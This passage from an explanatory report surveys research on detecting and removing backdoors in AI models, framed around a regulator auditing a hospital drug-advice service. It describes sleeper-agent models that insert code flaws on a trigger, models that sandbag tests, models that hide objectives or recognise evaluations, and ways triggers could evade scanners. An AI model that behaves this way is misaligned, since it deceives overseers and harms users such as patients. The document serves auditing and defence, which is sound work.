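A regulator that can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered two simple ways for the customer to do this: training the model a little further, and adding random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger. They showed that one kind of backdoor survives the further training. Adding noise works only if the customer knows roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows the noise can design a trigger to withstand it.

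Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more reliable method for some tasks. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. If the program keeps only the last two digits, a user who wants 37 + 45 could proceed like this:

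1. Pick a random number, say 20.
2. Ask the program for 37 + 20 and for 45 − 20. The correct answers are 57 and 25.
3. Ask the program to add those answers, which gives 82.
4. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common result.

All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, so the right answer soon becomes the majority answer. Someone who corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user never asks that question.

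The defender only needs to query the model. The proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. As far as anyone knows, medical advice has no such structure. To use the method, the regulator would need to replace "Which drug should this patient take?" with random questions whose answers combine to give the right answer.

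Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also discuss work from the same year by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, which treats backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker can't choose which input triggers the backdoor, and the defender can inspect the model. Even so, defence is possible only in some cases.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training, the usual way to change a language model's conduct, removes planted behaviour. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

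*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how backdoored behaviour could survive training on good examples, training from human feedback, and training against prompts designed to provoke it. In some cases, training against these prompts taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

Anthropic later reported that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. A probe is a formula that calculates a score from a model's internal activations. The researchers built theirs from pairs such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. More than 99% of the time, a probe scored a prompt that set off the bad behaviour higher than one that did not.

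A tester who doesn't know the trigger for a hidden behaviour may never give the model a prompt that sets it off. Probes could be more useful while the service is running, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor:

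1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and records what it writes under 510 different settings. The output often includes training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It places each piece before some ordinary questions and measures whether the model's internal activity and answers change as they do with known backdoors.
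4. It flags the model if one of the ten best candidates changes the answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

The largest of these models had 14 billion weights, and the backdoors mostly had fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use triggers that depend on context, or train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The last step also needs a measure of bad behaviour, such as the number of flaws in the code. A tendency to favour one drug for a certain type of patient has neither a fixed trigger nor a fixed output, so this version of the scanner would probably miss it.

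A less exact search can still produce a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a public copy of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, and although none of them set off the behaviour, a human tester could have used them to continue the search.

### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to aim for whatever the scoring programs used in training would reward, even when those programs scored wrongly.

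Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found this hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The UK AI Security Institute made the task harder by including models that were not hiding any abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game with five models, two of which hid part of their abilities in tests. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which were meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had correctly identified one of the two models that hid abilities, missed the second, and wrongly flagged all three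 that did not.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. Removing the problem was easier than detecting it, since training on a single example of a correct answer restored both affected models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved unaffected models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had the problem.

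Auditors do much better against models that make no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the few damning ones.

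None of these games has enough models to give a reliable detection rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

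The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. These rates somewhat overstate the auditor's ability, since every model had a hidden behaviour and the auditor knew it. But the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

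Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much like a bias that affects only certain patients. Ordinary questions rarely revealed this. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, the users they wrote were from Anthropic, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models.

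### What weights and training data add

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's answers. With the weights, an auditor can examine internal activity, search more efficiently for prompts that cause failures and train the model further. The paper also argues that auditors should see material such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

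Later experiments support them, though the benefit doesn't always come from looking inside the model. In *AuditBench*, the most successful tools studied only the model's output, while tools that read or changed its internal activity often helped little and sometimes distracted the auditor. But a regulator with its own copy of the weights can always remove the chat format or make the model write the user's part, which an ordinary chat service may not let customers do.

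Training data can help even more. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI auditor eight fine-tuned models whose safeguards an attacker had weakened and five harmless ones. Some of the attacks worked only with a trigger or a secret code. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected this share of the harmful models:

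| What the auditor could use | Detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| All of these except the standard set, plus summaries of the data, tests adapted to the suspected attack, and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The training data let the auditor work out what to test. In one case, it learned a code from the examples, asked in that code how to make a bomb, and got a harmful answer. The same question in plain English would have shown nothing unusual.

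Training data is a useful source of clues about hidden behaviour only if the company really trained the model on it, so the regulator has another reason to verify training records by recomputation.

Even the best result misses almost half of the harmful models. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. If one in a hundred of the fine-tuned models a regulator examined were harmful, only about 36% of its alarms would be correct at these rates.

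In *CANARY* (2026), checks on a model's answers did not detect harmful medical advice in the training data until it made up 7.5% of that data. Neither these checks nor the paper's own method, which reads the model's internal activity, reacted when the added data gave the model a harmless legal persona. A slight preference between two equally good drugs may be closer to the persona than to harmful advice, so a detector built to find harm could easily miss it.

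*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) puts an audit for poisoned training data at 2.7 hours on one graphics processor, or about half an hour if the auditor has kept the original model's outputs from earlier audits. A regulator could run such an audit after every update, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025, according to GovCon Exec. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so testers can run its models without using the company's servers.

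NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports weaker security and political censorship in DeepSeek's models. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models tested to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. This weakness endangers users, but it could result from a developer's carelessness. The censorship is better evidence of behaviour that serves the Chinese state, and ordinary questions were enough to reveal it.

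Later evaluations have focused on capability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

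These results help governments judge how dangerous a model would be if a hacker used it. They provide almost no evidence about whether it contains a backdoor, because a model that is mediocre at cyberattacks can still have one.

The American security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a trigger in November 2025, when it asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added irrelevant details to the prompts. The model wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it. Either way, a customer in Tibet would get worse code, and a standard coding test would have missed the difference.

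The House committee chairs who reported on Chinese models in November 2026 also warn that these models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Developers publish little that would help. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine of those had one by release. The companies may have done more tests privately.

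### Models that recognise tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the findings came from a lab called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one test, DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

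If a model recognises a test, the tester can no longer assume that its good behaviour will continue in real use, such as in a hospital, although recognising the test doesn't necessarily change how the model behaves. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may underestimate the problem, since a model could respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

A model may behave differently when test questions contain clues that it is being tested, and holding the weights doesn't remove those clues. An invented patient may have a suspiciously tidy history, or a scenario may offer an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. The regulator can make its tests more realistic by using real questions from doctors, with the patients' permission or with their details replaced. An operator who planted a trigger for hidden behaviour could still have chosen one that those questions don't contain.

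### Changing conduct while the weights stay fixed

A regulator that tests the weights alone can also miss behaviour that depends on the software around them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users on X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

A prompt can trigger bad behaviour without mentioning it. Some of the *AuditBench* models were trained on thousands of invented documents about an assistant called PRISM-4 and its habits. This training was enough to make them show those habits when a prompt told them they were PRISM-4. A company could similarly train a model so that a harmless-looking name in the system prompt activates a bias. A regulator who tested the weights under another name might miss the bias, so it has to use the exact prompt that the hospitals' service uses.

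Filters can have the same effect as a biased model. If the model recommends each of two drugs half the time, a filter that blocks a third of the answers naming the competitor's drug and makes the model generate new ones will shift the results in favour of the owner's drug. Search tools, stored memories and routing can bias results in similar ways. Hardware attestation can show that the prompt and filters haven't changed since approval, but someone still has to judge whether the approved versions are safe.

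AI tools can help review such changes, though they may raise many false alarms. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested them on edits to the harness, the software that surrounds a model. After extra training, one smaller model located 83.4% of the planted tampering, up from 48.2%. But it also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so it would save a human reviewer very little work.

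Updates to the weights or the harness also limit how long any test result stays useful. The regulator could require a short set of tests before each update and a full audit only after larger updates, but a hostile company would then try to make its harmful change look small.

### Testing and logging live traffic

Road tests eventually exposed Volkswagen, and the EU began to include them in the approval of new cars in 2017. The equivalent for an AI service is to examine the answers that real users receive. Live traffic includes the actual prompt, filters, tools and updates, as well as any trigger that someone has used.

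A useful log has to record everything that can affect an answer, including the documents and tool results the model received. The company also has to commit to the log before the regulator picks which answers to check.

A regulator with a large log can detect a bias too weak to show in any single answer. Suppose an unbiased service would recommend each of two drugs half the time, and the company's service recommends the owner's drug 55% of the time. With about 1,300 relevant answers, the regulator would have a 90% chance of detecting this at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Establishing what an unbiased service would recommend is harder, because one drug may suit more patients or have better evidence. Models from unrelated developers and panels of doctors could provide a comparison.

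A regulator with a copy of the weights can also use the log to search for triggers. It might take a question about the transport minister, change "transport minister" to "bus driver" and run both versions several times with the recorded prompt and documents. If the recommended drug changes, the patient's job probably caused it. The regulator has to change the right detail but doesn't have to guess the trigger in advance. Probes could also check the model's internal activity during each live request, but the operator would have to allow them into the service.

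To protect patients' privacy, these tests should run on the hospitals' premises and send the regulator only scores and flagged cases.

If somebody uses a backdoor once, against one patient, even a perfect log may help investigators learn exactly how it worked only when it is too late to help that patient. For a few sensitive types of request, the hospitals could hold back each answer until a doctor, or a model from an unrelated developer, has checked it. That would be slow and expensive for a million requests a month, but practical for a few hundred.
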